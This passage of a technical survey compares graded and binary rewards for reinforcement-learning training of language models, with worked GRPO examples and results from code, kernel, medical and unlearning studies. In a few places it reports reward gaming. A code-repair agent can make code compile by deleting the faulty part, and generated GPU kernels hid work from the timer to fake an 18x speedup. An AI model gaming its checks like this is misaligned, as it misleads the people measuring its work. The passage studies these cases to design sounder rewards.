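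Better signals than entropy seem to exist. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces it with a measure of disagreement at each token, used as a proxy for the probability that the token is correct. When training used only groups with equal scores, this method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. If the proxy is accurate, it shows where an answer went wrong, which a binary reward can't do. But the model is then learning from a graded score of its tokens, so the reward is no longer binary in practice.

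### Help from a teacher

A stronger model (the teacher) or a written solution can supply information that the policy lacks. One option is to train directly on the teacher's answers. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions, and RSTG trains the policy to imitate the teacher when every answer in a group is wrong. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* found no clear advantage for these methods over ones without a teacher. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, ReLIFT scored 28.1 on text tasks, 46.9 on image tasks and 49.6 on video tasks, compared with 29.0, 45.8 and 50.7 for RL-ZVP, which has no teacher. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

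The other option is to put the help in the prompt. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* does this and keeps the teacher out of the loss, and so does Scaf-GRPO, which gives hints in stages. The policy still writes its own answers and the checker still scores them 0 or 1, but a hint makes success more likely. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of its groups of eight answers contain both correct and incorrect ones. If a hint raises the success probability to 30%, that share rises to 94%.

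Hints also enlarge the expected gradient, which more sampling cannot do. They give the model information about the solution, although two wrong answers to the hinted prompt still get the same reward. The update raises the probability of a correct answer given the hint, but the model later has to answer without one, so the method works only if what it learns from the hinted prompt carries over to the original.

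## What changes in the update when the reward measures how good an answer is?

A graded reward can change the direction of the update as well as its size. With a binary reward, the expected update for a prompt always points along $\nabla p$, the gradient of the probability of passing. A graded reward also distinguishes better from worse answers among those that pass and among those that fail, so it can still produce an update when all the answers pass or all of them fail.

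### Eight correct programs

Suppose a model writes eight correct programs for the same task. They run 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.0 times as fast as a reference program. A correctness reward gives all eight the same score, so every advantage is zero. A reward for running more than twice as fast as the reference gives 1 to the last program and 0 to the rest. The trainer could also use the speedup itself as the reward, which has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.63 in this group. GRPO then gives these advantages:

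| Speedup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward: faster than 2× | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Reward: speedup | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.47 | −0.32 | 0 | +0.63 | +2.37 |

The update makes the 1.9× program more likely when the reward is the speedup itself. Under the 2× threshold, that program gets the same negative weight as the programs that gained no speed.

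The graded reward also makes the slowest programs less likely, even though they are correct. A correct program can become less likely even when another program in the group fails. If one of the two slowest programs gave a wrong output and scored 0, the other would still get an advantage of −0.47, whereas a correctness reward would give it +0.38.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compares a binary reward to a cliff and a graded one to a ramp. A binary reward changes only when an answer crosses the threshold between wrong and right, so most small improvements leave it unchanged. A graded reward can differ between two wrong answers when one is closer to correct.

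### Variance within and between classes

The law of total variance makes this exact. Divide a prompt's answers into those that pass a check, with probability $p$, and those that fail. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean graded rewards of the two classes, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ the variances within them. Then

$$\text{Var}(r) = \underbrace{p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^2}_{\text{between the classes}} + \underbrace{p\,\sigma_+^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_-^2}_{\text{within the classes}}.$$

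A binary reward has only the first part, with $\mu_+ = 1$ and $\mu_- = 0$. The speedups of the eight programs have a variance of 0.40. If the check is "faster than 2×", 0.32 of this variance is between the classes and 0.08 is within the failing class, so the binary reward discards a fifth of it. If the check is correctness, all of the variance is within the passing class, so the binary reward discards all of it.

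The expected gradient splits in the same way. It equals the covariance between the reward and the score function $s$, and the matching law for covariances gives

$$\nabla V = (\mu_+ - \mu_-)\,\nabla p \;+\; p\,\text{Cov}(r, s \mid \text{pass}) \;+\; (1-p)\,\text{Cov}(r, s \mid \text{fail}).$$

A binary reward produces only the first term, which vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The third term keeps nearly its full weight on a prompt that the model almost never solves, so partial credit for wrong answers can enlarge the expected gradient there. Score differences among correct answers can also enlarge it when the model almost always solves the prompt, because the second term then keeps nearly its full weight. Both terms are covariances, so random differences in score add nothing to either.

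A trainer can turn a graded score into a binary reward by applying a threshold, but cannot recover the score from the binary reward. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this principle to arrange rewards in a hierarchy. They train models to stop revealing particular facts, and their binary reward is 1 if an answer contains no forbidden term. A count of the forbidden terms gives the trainer more information, and a list of which terms appeared gives more still. A program can compute all three, so a verifiable reward need not be binary. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that sampling more answers cannot recover what the threshold discards, because the same information is lost from every additional answer.

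A graded reward can have a smaller variance than a binary one. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) gives the example of scores spread evenly within a distance $\delta$ of the threshold. The graded variance is $\delta^2/3$, which approaches zero as $\delta$ shrinks, while the binary variance stays at 0.25 because half of the answers pass and half fail. With a threshold of 2, for example, a binary reward would split eight programs with speedups between 1.99 and 2.01 into passes and failures, even though the differences between them hardly matter.

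The source of the variance also matters. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) applies the law of total variance to a pass/fail check that requires an answer to be both readable and correct. If the two are independent, with probabilities $p_f$ and $p_c$, the share of the variance that comes from correctness among readable answers is $(1-p_c)/(1-p_f p_c)$. If 30% of answers are readable and 80% of those are correct, this share is 26%, and the other 74% comes from the difference between readable and unreadable answers.

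Rewards with several parts raise the same issue. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support a claim, adds up scores for format, use of evidence, reasoning and the final label. A difference in any one part changes the total unless the other parts cancel it. The model made format errors 28% of the time before reinforcement learning, so about 93% of groups of eight answers would include both correct and incorrect formatting. As in Gupta's Countdown runs, the model may learn only the format from such groups.

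### Why only the shape of the reward matters to GRPO

Suppose the trainer replaces every reward in a group by $r' = \alpha r + \beta$, with $\alpha > 0$. The mean becomes $\alpha\,\text{mean}(r) + \beta$ and the standard deviation becomes $\alpha\,\text{std}(r)$, so

$$\frac{r_i' - \text{mean}(r')}{\text{std}(r')} = \frac{\alpha\,(r_i - \text{mean}(r))}{\alpha\,\text{std}(r)} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}}.$$

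Scoring the eight programs by percentage gain (0%, 0%, 10% and so on up to 200%) would therefore give the same advantages as scoring them by speedup. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports that four such transformations produced no systematic change in the training coefficients in a numerical check. The invariance is slightly inexact because implementations add a constant to the denominator, but this matters only when the rewards are almost equal.

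Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ from group to group, GRPO's advantages also don't reflect how large the reward differences are on each prompt. *ViRA* (2026) considers a group in which one answer scores $\epsilon$ lower than the rest. That answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$ however small $\epsilon$ is. Likewise, if seven of the eight programs had a speedup of 1.00 and the last had 1.01, the last would get +2.65, the same as for beating the 2× threshold. RLOO and Dr. GRPO also remove any constant added to all the rewards in a group, but they keep the scale of the differences, so the last program would get an advantage of only about 0.01. *ViRA* divides all advantages in a batch by one common number, which preserves their relative sizes across prompts.

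With groups of two, GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their rewards. Only which reward is higher matters (*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, 2025). Graded rewards therefore help at this group size only by breaking ties between answers that a binary reward would score the same.

The invariance applies to the total reward, not to its parts. Suppose one program scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for readability, and another scores 0.5 for both. The first has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. If the trainer doubles the readability scores, the second has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.3. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling can reverse preferences in this way, and avoids the problem by standardising each part separately before adding the results.

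### The main forms of graded reward

When a GRPO group has more than two answers, designing a graded reward means choosing its shape, which is how it spaces the scores between worse and better answers. Much of the variety in these shapes comes from work on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, because their speed is easy to measure and hard to improve.

A reward can be proportional to measured performance. *CUDA-L1* (2025), for example, divides the reference program's running time by the new program's. Timings of the same program vary a lot, so it takes the median of many averaged measurements and rounds the result towards 1, so that a speedup of 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00. Without the rounding, two equally fast programs would rarely get the same reward, and GRPO could give them different advantages because of timing noise.

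Outliers are another difficulty. If the fastest of the eight programs had a speedup of 100 instead of 3.0, it would get an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven would get between −0.39 and −0.36. The proportional reward would then work almost exactly like the 2× threshold.

A logarithmic reward increases equally for equal ratios, so going from 1× to 2× adds as much as going from 2× to 4×. With the speedup of 100, the advantages of the other seven programs would range from −0.53 to −0.09, which preserves more of their differences. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) gives another reason to use the logarithm, which is that doubling the speed of a well-optimised kernel is arguably harder than making an unoptimised one 50 times as fast, though it uses the score to guide a search rather than to train a model. Guo, Lin and Yang (2026), in *DRTriton*, also chose the logarithm after trying powers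 of the speedup. Unlike GRPO, their method uses it to weight the correct programs in a term that makes all of them more likely, so a slow correct program gets a smaller increase in probability instead of a decrease.

A milestone reward gives fixed scores for passing set levels. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) give −1 for an incorrect kernel and 1 for a correct one. The score rises to 2 if the kernel takes over 5% less time than the ordinary mode of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and to 3 if it also beats PyTorch's automatic compiler by that margin. They don't use raw speedup as the reward because it has outliers and because a large speedup may reflect a task that is easy to speed up rather than good code.

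Suppose the reference for the eight programs is PyTorch's ordinary mode, and the compiler is 1.4 times as fast. The three shapes then give these GRPO advantages:

| Speedup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.47 | −0.32 | 0 | +0.63 | +2.37 |
| Logarithmic | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.68 | −0.44 | −0.21 | +0.20 | +0.87 | +2.17 |
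| Milestone | −1.44 | −1.44 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 | +1.12 | +1.12 | +1.12 |

The milestone reward spreads credit over three programs instead of concentrating it on one, but it gives 1.5× and 3.0× the same score. Once every program in a group has passed the last milestone, the scores are equal again and the updates stop.

A tiered reward gives separate ranges to different stages of success. In *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, a kernel that crashes or does not compile scores −3, one with wrong output scores −2, and a correct one scores the natural logarithm of its speedup. The gaps are meant to keep nearly correct kernels below correct ones, and they do unless the correct kernel is more than about seven times slower than the reference. Tiers matter most early in training. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) puts the typical success rate at that stage at about 6%, so with a binary reward about 61% of groups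 of eight would have equal scores because every kernel failed. Adding a speed reward only for correct kernels would leave those scores equal. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes many kernels that scored 0 although they needed only a small fix to compile.

Partial credit measures how much of a task an answer completes. For code, this can be the share of tests passed, which *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses to set the penalty for incorrect kernels. Verma also lists F1, which balances how much of an answer is right against how much of the right answer it includes, and intersection over union, which divides the overlap of two image regions by their combined area. Numerical answers in mathematics give little basis for partial credit, because a number closer to the right one may come from worse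 reasoning. Verma recommends rewarding intermediate steps only if each can be checked independently.

For tasks without such a measure, a rubric breaks quality into a list of criteria. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward is the average of $K$ yes-or-no judgements on a checklist. Averaging also reduces the noise in the grading. If a judge answers "yes" with probability 0.8, the variance is 0.16 for a single judgement and 0.016 for the average of ten independent ones. Averaging reduces the noise less when the judgements tend to be wrong together.

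A distance-to-goal reward measures how far a result is from the best possible one. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) ask AI agents to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects, and intend the scores to be usable as rewards. A useless model scores 0, the project's own algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1, with scores rising linearly between these points. The score depends heavily on the scale used to measure distance. One task uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text and is 1 for perfect prediction. Lowering it from the original algorithm's 53.4 to 16.2 covers 71% of the distance to 1 in raw units, but only 30% on a logarithmic scale, which is normally used to measure prediction error. The benchmark uses the logarithmic scale, so the score is 0.37 rather than 0.74.

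### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for progress, an old reinforcement learning technique known as reward shaping, can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on a paper of the same name, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. A step forward and a step back together give $(-1+3)-1 = +1$, so the agent collects more reward by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

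Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this problem by charging for lost progress. They give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is, and add

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by the action $a$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In the bicycle example, the step back now costs an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2. The theorem states that the shaped problem has exactly the same optimal policies as the original, even if the potential is a poor estimate.

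Adding up the bonuses shows why. Over an episode of $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If episodes end, the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. The total bonus over an episode is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on what the agent did. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the problem, any bonus that isn't potential-based may change which policy is best.

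For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and all rollouts in a group start from the same prompt. Potential-based shaping therefore adds the same constant, $-\Phi(x)$, to the total reward of each rollout when $\gamma = 1$. RLOO and GRPO subtract that constant, so equal scores within a group stay equal. If the trainer instead credits each token with the sum of the rewards that follow it, shaping changes that sum from $r$ to $r - \Phi(s_t)$. The potential then acts as a separate baseline for each token, which can reduce noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for agents that learn a table of values: shaping has the same effect as starting the table at the potential.

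A bonus can resemble potential-based shaping without meeting the theorem's conditions. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded agents for predicting their next observation more accurately than before. These bonuses cancel over an episode, leaving a total of at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task. The theorem does not apply because the potential depends on the policy's predictions as well as the state, and normalisation can magnify even a bonus this small.

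A graded score for the finished answer violates the condition on final states. Giving the final text a potential equal to its quality $q(y)$ changes the total reward to $r + q(y) - \Phi(x)$, which now differs between rollouts. This difference lets the score break ties but also removes the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that awarding each milestone bonus only once prevents an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which behaviour earns the most reward.

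Giving partial credit for tests passed can rank imperfect policies differently from a binary reward. With partial credit, a policy whose programs always pass nine tests out of ten earns an average of 0.9 but never solves the task, while a policy that passes all ten tests 80% of the time and none otherwise earns an average of 0.8. Partial credit therefore ranks the first policy higher, whereas a binary reward ranks the second higher. If only correct programs can get full marks, a policy that always gets full marks is best under both rewards.

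Rewards for speed can likewise favour taking risks with correctness. Suppose a model can write either a safe program that is always correct and runs at 1.2×, or a risky one that runs at 3.0× if it works. A correctness reward always favours the safe program. A proportional reward with 0 for failures favours the risky one if it works more than 40% of the time, since $0.4 \times 3.0 = 1.2$. With the logarithmic reward and −2 for a wrong output, the risky program must work at least 70% of the time to be favoured. With Dai and colleagues' milestones, it must work at least 75% of the time if the safe program beats PyTorch's ordinary mode but not its compiler.

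## Do models trained on graded rewards keep improving where binary rewards stop?

Sometimes they do. In two direct comparisons, one on writing engineering simulations and one on drawing boxes around objects in photographs, models trained on a graded reward ended up clearly better than models trained on a binary version of it. In three others, on unlearning, code generation and code repair, the final results were close, although models trained on the graded reward sometimes reached them sooner.

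Verma offers a rule for deciding when to try a graded reward. When progress stops, the trainer should change the reward if most groups have zero variance, but end training if scores within groups still differ, because the model has then reached its ceiling. In the hardest of Verma's mathematics runs, 70% of steps had no gradient. The rule depends on the model improving again once updates return. But a graded reward can produce more updates without speeding up learning, and it can speed up learning without raising the model's final performance.

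### More updates

A medical study shows how many more updates a graded reward can allow. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B to answer questions about the heart. Each question had a rubric of 4 to 25 criteria, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call the emergency services. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each criterion separately. Training took 1,000 steps, and in each step Qwen3-14B wrote six answers to one question.

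The researchers then applied several reward formulas to the same 6,000 judged answers. A pass/fail reward gave a nonzero score to 21 answers (0.35%) and gave 0 to an answer with a rubric score of 92%. The researchers' two graded rewards gave a nonzero score to 62.2%. The 21 passing answers came from at most 21 of the 1,000 groups, so in at least 979 groups every answer would have had the same pass/fail score of 0.

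These figures count possible updates and do not compare trained models. The answers came from a run with a different reward, and the study includes no model trained on pass/fail. It does compare several graded rewards by the accuracy of the resulting models on 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics by physicians:

| Reward used in GRPO | Accuracy |
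|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 36.2% |
| Weighted share of criteria met | 39.6% |
| One overall grade from the judge | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 49.8% |
| Complexity-aware | 50.2% |

The weighted share and the overall grade come from an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards. The researchers designed the other two, a hybrid reward and a complexity-aware reward. The hybrid reward gives up to 15 points in proportion to the criteria met, subtracts a penalty for harmful content and adds 5 points for a flawless answer. The complexity-aware reward raises the penalised score to the power 1.2 and adds a bonus for long rubrics.

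All four rewards give partial credit, but the gains from training on them ranged from 3.4 to 14 points, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried a reward that gave every one of the 6,000 answers a nonzero score and correlated at 0.95 with the rubric score. GRPO with this reward did not significantly improve the model. The number of nonzero scores is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will improve.

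Ahmadi and colleagues credit part of their success to the bonus for long rubrics, which they expect to produce larger updates on harder questions. But all six answers to a question are graded with the same rubric, so the bonus rescales their rewards equally and GRPO's normalisation cancels it. This fits the results, since the hybrid reward did just as well without the bonus.

Answer length may explain some of the gain, because longer answers have more room to cover all the criteria. The models trained on the two successful rewards took almost 10 seconds per answer, compared with 5.4 seconds before GRPO and about 6.2 seconds with the less successful rewards. The models may also have learned what one particular judge accepts, because GPT-OSS-120B judged both the training and test answers. A clinician found 34 of 56 answers from the complexity-aware model acceptable, but did not rate any answers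 from the model before GRPO.

Improvement also plateaued with graded rewards. Most of it came in the first 500 steps, and the second 500 added little.

### Faster early learning

Zaradoukas and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, on both kinds of reward to make it stop revealing facts about 20 famous people. They used GRPO with groups of eight, and every run lasted 1,500 steps with the same training settings.

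They compared the binary reward for avoiding every forbidden term with two graded rewards. The exponential reward is $e^{-m/0.5}$ for an answer with $m$ forbidden terms, which gives 1 for none, 0.135 for one and 0.018 for two. The PageRank reward starts at 1 and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden term that appears, with larger penalties for terms closely connected to the person. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, identifies those terms from a network of related terms. For Stephen King, the penalties for his name and *The Shining* are larger than those for minor details. Two minor terms might lower the reward by 0.2 in total, while two central ones would lower it to 0. The exponential reward would be 0.018 in both cases.

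The PageRank reward was much faster at first. After 100 steps, the model reproduced on average 25.2% less of the correct answer than at the start with the PageRank reward, and 13.3% less with the binary reward. The PageRank run reached a 37.1% reduction by step 500, and the binary run needed all 1,500 steps to get there. But the PageRank run gained only 3.1 more points in its last 1,000 steps, so its lead shrank from 11.9 points at step 100 to 3.1 at step 1,500.

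The table below shows the final scores, where a lower score means the model revealed less. The last column gives the average percentage reduction across the three tests.

| Reward | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 | |
| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 | 37% |
| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 | 35% |
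| PageRank, original weights | 0.397 | 0.354 | 0.393 | 37% |
| PageRank, evenly spaced weights | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.416 | 37% |
| PageRank, softmax weights | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 | 40% |

The fast run used the softmax version, which spreads the penalties more evenly over the terms. It is the only graded reward in the table that finished more than a fraction of a point ahead of the binary one. The researchers chose this version, and the constant 0.5 in the exponential reward, based on their results on the same benchmark. The binary reward had only its default settings, so part of the final three-point lead may come from picking the best of several attempts. The scores also varied widely between people, with standard deviations of about 0.14 to 0.22, and the study reports no test comparing the rewards person by person.

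The model forgot faster with the softmax version, but it did not lose more related knowledge than with the binary reward. On fill-in-the-blank questions about neighbouring facts, which it was supposed to remember, it scored 0.604 before training, 0.473 after training with the softmax version, and 0.458 after training with the binary reward.

Zaradoukas and colleagues write that both graded rewards consistently outperform the binary one, but the exponential reward finished slightly behind the binary reward on all three tests. They also argue that graded rewards keep producing updates near the end of training, when the binary reward's updates vanish. However, an answer without forbidden terms gets exactly 1 under each of the three rewards, so a group of such answers has zero variance under all of them. The graded rewards add information only about answers that contain forbidden terms, so they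 can help most at the start, when most answers still do. This may be why the PageRank run's lead shrank.

Their theory also predicts that PageRank is faster than the exponential reward, but that reasoning is flawed too. It assumes that the typical size of an advantage grows with the spread of the graded rewards, but GRPO's normalisation removes that spread. If PageRank is better than the exponential reward, the more likely reason is that it ranks the failing answers in a more useful order.

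*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found a similar result with a reward for the share of unit tests passed. Under GRPO, models learned faster early on but did not reach a higher final level.

### A higher final level

The clearest case of a language model improving with a graded reward after a binary one had failed to help comes from ocean engineering. In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs for OrcaFlex, which simulates mooring lines, pipelines and other offshore equipment. In one task, the model wrote a program for lowering a 65-tonne load to the seabed. The program ran to the end but was still wrong. It had changed the properties of the lines, and its touchdown time was off by 0.93 seconds, when the task allowed an error of 0.01 seconds.

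The researchers first trained the model on 12,000 verified examples and then used GRPO with one of two rewards, keeping the other settings the same. The binary reward was for completing the whole task. The graded reward had four levels, so that a program that ran but failed the engineering checks scored higher than one that didn't run. Only a program that passed every check got the full reward. The test had 665 tasks, with one attempt at each:

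| Training | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 311 | 46.77% |
| Supervised, then GRPO with binary reward | 309 | 46.47% |
| Supervised, then GRPO with four-level reward | 342 | 51.43% |

GRPO with the binary reward produced no measurable improvement, while GRPO with the four-level reward added 31 solved tasks. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.7 points, so the five-point gap is probably real. The uncertainty may be smaller because both models answered the same tasks. The test counted only fully correct programs, so the model trained on partial credit could not score higher just by writing more programs that ran.

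Like the rewards in the unlearning study, the four-level reward distinguishes only between failing answers, yet it led to a higher final level. This may be because the binary reward was enough for unlearning, where it eventually produced a large improvement, but not for OrcaFlex. If a model almost never writes a fully correct program for a task, partial credit can provide updates that binary training would lack for the whole run. The success rate for each training task would show whether this was the reason.

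A graded reward can also distinguish between answers that would all pass a binary test. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests this with an image network instead of a language model. The network draws a box around an object in a photograph by choosing the position, width and height from 50 values each. The score is the box's overlap with the correct box, measured by intersection over union. The paper compares training on the full score with training on two binary versions, which give 1 for an overlap above 0.5 or above 0.75. It repeats the comparison with 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 rollouts per image and keeps everything else the same.

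The table shows roughly what share of boxes met each standard on new images:

| Overlap required | Trained on "above 0.5" | Trained on "above 0.75" | Trained on the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 24% | 39% |

Each binary reward did as well as the full score at its own threshold, and the full score was better only above it. A network trained on "above 0.5" gets no extra reward for improving a box that already overlaps by 0.55. Only 38% of its boxes that met the 0.5 standard also met the 0.75 standard, compared with 81% for the network trained on the full score. As the number of rollouts rose, the networks trained on binary rewards stopped improving at the stricter standards, while the network trained on the full score continued to improve.

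The runs used slightly different objectives. Training on the full score used TailRL, which raises the average log-probability of exceeding each possible score, while training on the binary rewards used MaxRL, which raises the log-probability of exceeding one threshold. This difference matters little to the comparison because TailRL is identical to MaxRL when the reward is binary. But the result does not carry over directly to GRPO or RLOO, which the researchers did not run with the binary rewards. On the full score, both did worse with 1,024 rollouts per image than TailRL did with 16.

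The task also suits graded rewards unusually well. The overlap measures exactly what the trainer wants, and a network can improve a box by moving one edge slightly. A language model often has to change its whole approach to turn an acceptable answer into an excellent one, and the score may be only a proxy for quality.

### When the middle level makes little difference

In code repair, a graded reward barely changed the final result. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to fix C and C++ code that does not compile (*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*). The model works as an agent, taking up to 50 steps to read files, edit them and run the compiler. Its reward is 0 if the code still doesn't compile. If the code compiles, a second model, Kimi-K2.5, compares the repair with a developer's. The reward is 1 if the two repairs do the same thing and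 0.5 if they do not.

After 239 steps with this reward, the researchers continued training from the same checkpoint in two runs. One kept the three levels, and about 30% of its rollouts received the middle score. The other used a binary reward, which gave 0 to rollouts that would have received the middle score. By the end, the model trained with three levels solved 48.0% of 400 test tasks and the model trained with the binary reward solved 47.5%, a difference of two tasks.

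Two tasks are far too few to show an advantage. Human reviewers disagreed with 40 of the 400 judge verdicts they checked on repairs that compiled. The binary run also started from a checkpoint trained for 239 steps with the three-level reward, so it kept whatever the model had learned from the middle level. The comparison shows that removing the middle level late in training did not greatly reduce the number of correct repairs, but it leaves open how much the original model would have improved with a binary reward from the start.

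Other measures differed more. In the binary run, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.75% to 84.25%, while the three-level run finished at 86.25%. The share of edits the editing tool could apply fell from 79.1% to 71.7% in the binary run, while the three-level run finished at 81.1%. The binary run also reached the 50-step limit more often in training. The middle level seems to have helped the agent keep using its tools properly, but this hardly increased the number of correct repairs.

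The top level of the reward mattered more. Li and colleagues also trained the original model with a reward of 1 for any code that compiled. The share of code that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, and the number of correct repairs did not increase. An agent can make code compile by deleting the part that causes the error, and this reward scores that as highly as a real repair.

The largest improvement after the checkpoint came from grading the individual steps of a repair. In a third continuation, the final reward still had three levels, but Kimi-K2.5 also gave each step a score between 0 and 1 for how much it helped. The trainer used these scores to concentrate the update on the most helpful steps of a successful repair and the least helpful steps of an unsuccessful one. This raised accuracy from 48.0% to 53.0%, a statistically significant gain of 20 tasks, and cut the average number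 of steps from 23.5 to 17.0.

The step scores only multiply a rollout's advantage, so they have no effect in a zero-variance group, where every advantage is zero. The extra 20 tasks must therefore have come from better use of groups that were already producing updates.

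## What happened when models were rewarded for faster code?

Models rewarded for speed learned to write faster programs. In two studies, rewarding models for passing set speed thresholds produced faster code than rewarding the measured speed directly. Much of the improvement in this field also came from other changes, such as showing the model its compiler errors and timings and letting it try again.

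Speed is a good test of rewards proportional to performance because programmers can nearly always make a correct program faster. Scores can therefore differ even when every answer is correct, as with the eight programs in the earlier example.

### Measuring speed

A GPU kernel typically carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, by splitting it into thousands of small calculations that run at once. PyTorch has ready-made kernels for common operations. A neural network runs many of them in a row, and each reads its input from the GPU's memory and writes its result back. A kernel that combines several operations can avoid the intermediate reads and writes. Better algorithms can also make kernels faster. In one task from *CUDA-L1*, the reference program multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix as if the first had no zeros. The model's kernel only scales each row of the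 second matrix, which makes it 64 times as fast.

The task of writing faster code comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 problems that range from single operations to whole neural networks. Each problem supplies a PyTorch program, and the model writes a replacement in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. A test program checks that both programs give the same output on random inputs, then computes the speedup, $t_{\text{reference}}/t_{\text{new}}$, from their running times.

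Timing noise can be large on a busy machine. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this by ranking solutions to programming-contest problems by speed against human solutions. When they timed unchanged programs on the machines also running the training, a program's rank moved by 41 percentage points on average. On a separate cluster that isolated each run, it moved by about 3 points. The original test inputs were also too small. Programs ran for an average of 0.088 seconds, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide a program's rank. The researchers therefore generated larger inputs that took longer to process.

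*CUDA-L1* describes even more elaborate precautions for GPU kernels. The trainer gives each new kernel its own GPU for 30 minutes and repeatedly runs the kernel and the reference program on it, in random order because whichever runs later benefits from a warmed-up GPU. It then splits the measurements into seven batches and discards the result if the batches differ too much. If the speedup is above 3x, or more than twice the previous record, a second GPU must reproduce it to within 10%.

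Even careful timing can show a false speedup if it leaves out some of the work. KernelBench timed only the GPU's main queue of operations, and in an early run 82 of the 250 generated kernels put work in other queues. The reported average speedup was 18×, although the computation was no faster. The researchers changed the timer to wait for every queue and added a second model to inspect kernels whose reward jumped suddenly. They also clipped unusually high rewards to limit any single kernel's influence on training, whether or not its speedup was real.

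### A plateau despite a reward for speed

The reward in *Kevin* is 0 for a kernel that fails and

$$r = 0.3 + \frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{new}}}$$

for a correct one. A correct kernel that runs half as fast as PyTorch earns 0.8, and one that runs twice as fast earns 2.3. The researchers used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on 180 KernelBench tasks. For each task the model wrote 16 kernels, each in a single attempt. The average reward had levelled off by step 50, when the run ended.

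The researchers attribute this plateau to the zeros given to nearly correct kernels, which training discouraged as much as badly wrong ones. Ties between correct kernels are an unlikely cause, because two kernels rarely run at exactly the same speed. The researchers also observed that the model concentrated on getting kernels right and avoided risky optimisations. This can be the best policy, as in the earlier example of safe and risky programs. Under this reward, a risky 2× kernel has a higher expected score than a safe 0.8× one only if it works more than 48% of the time.

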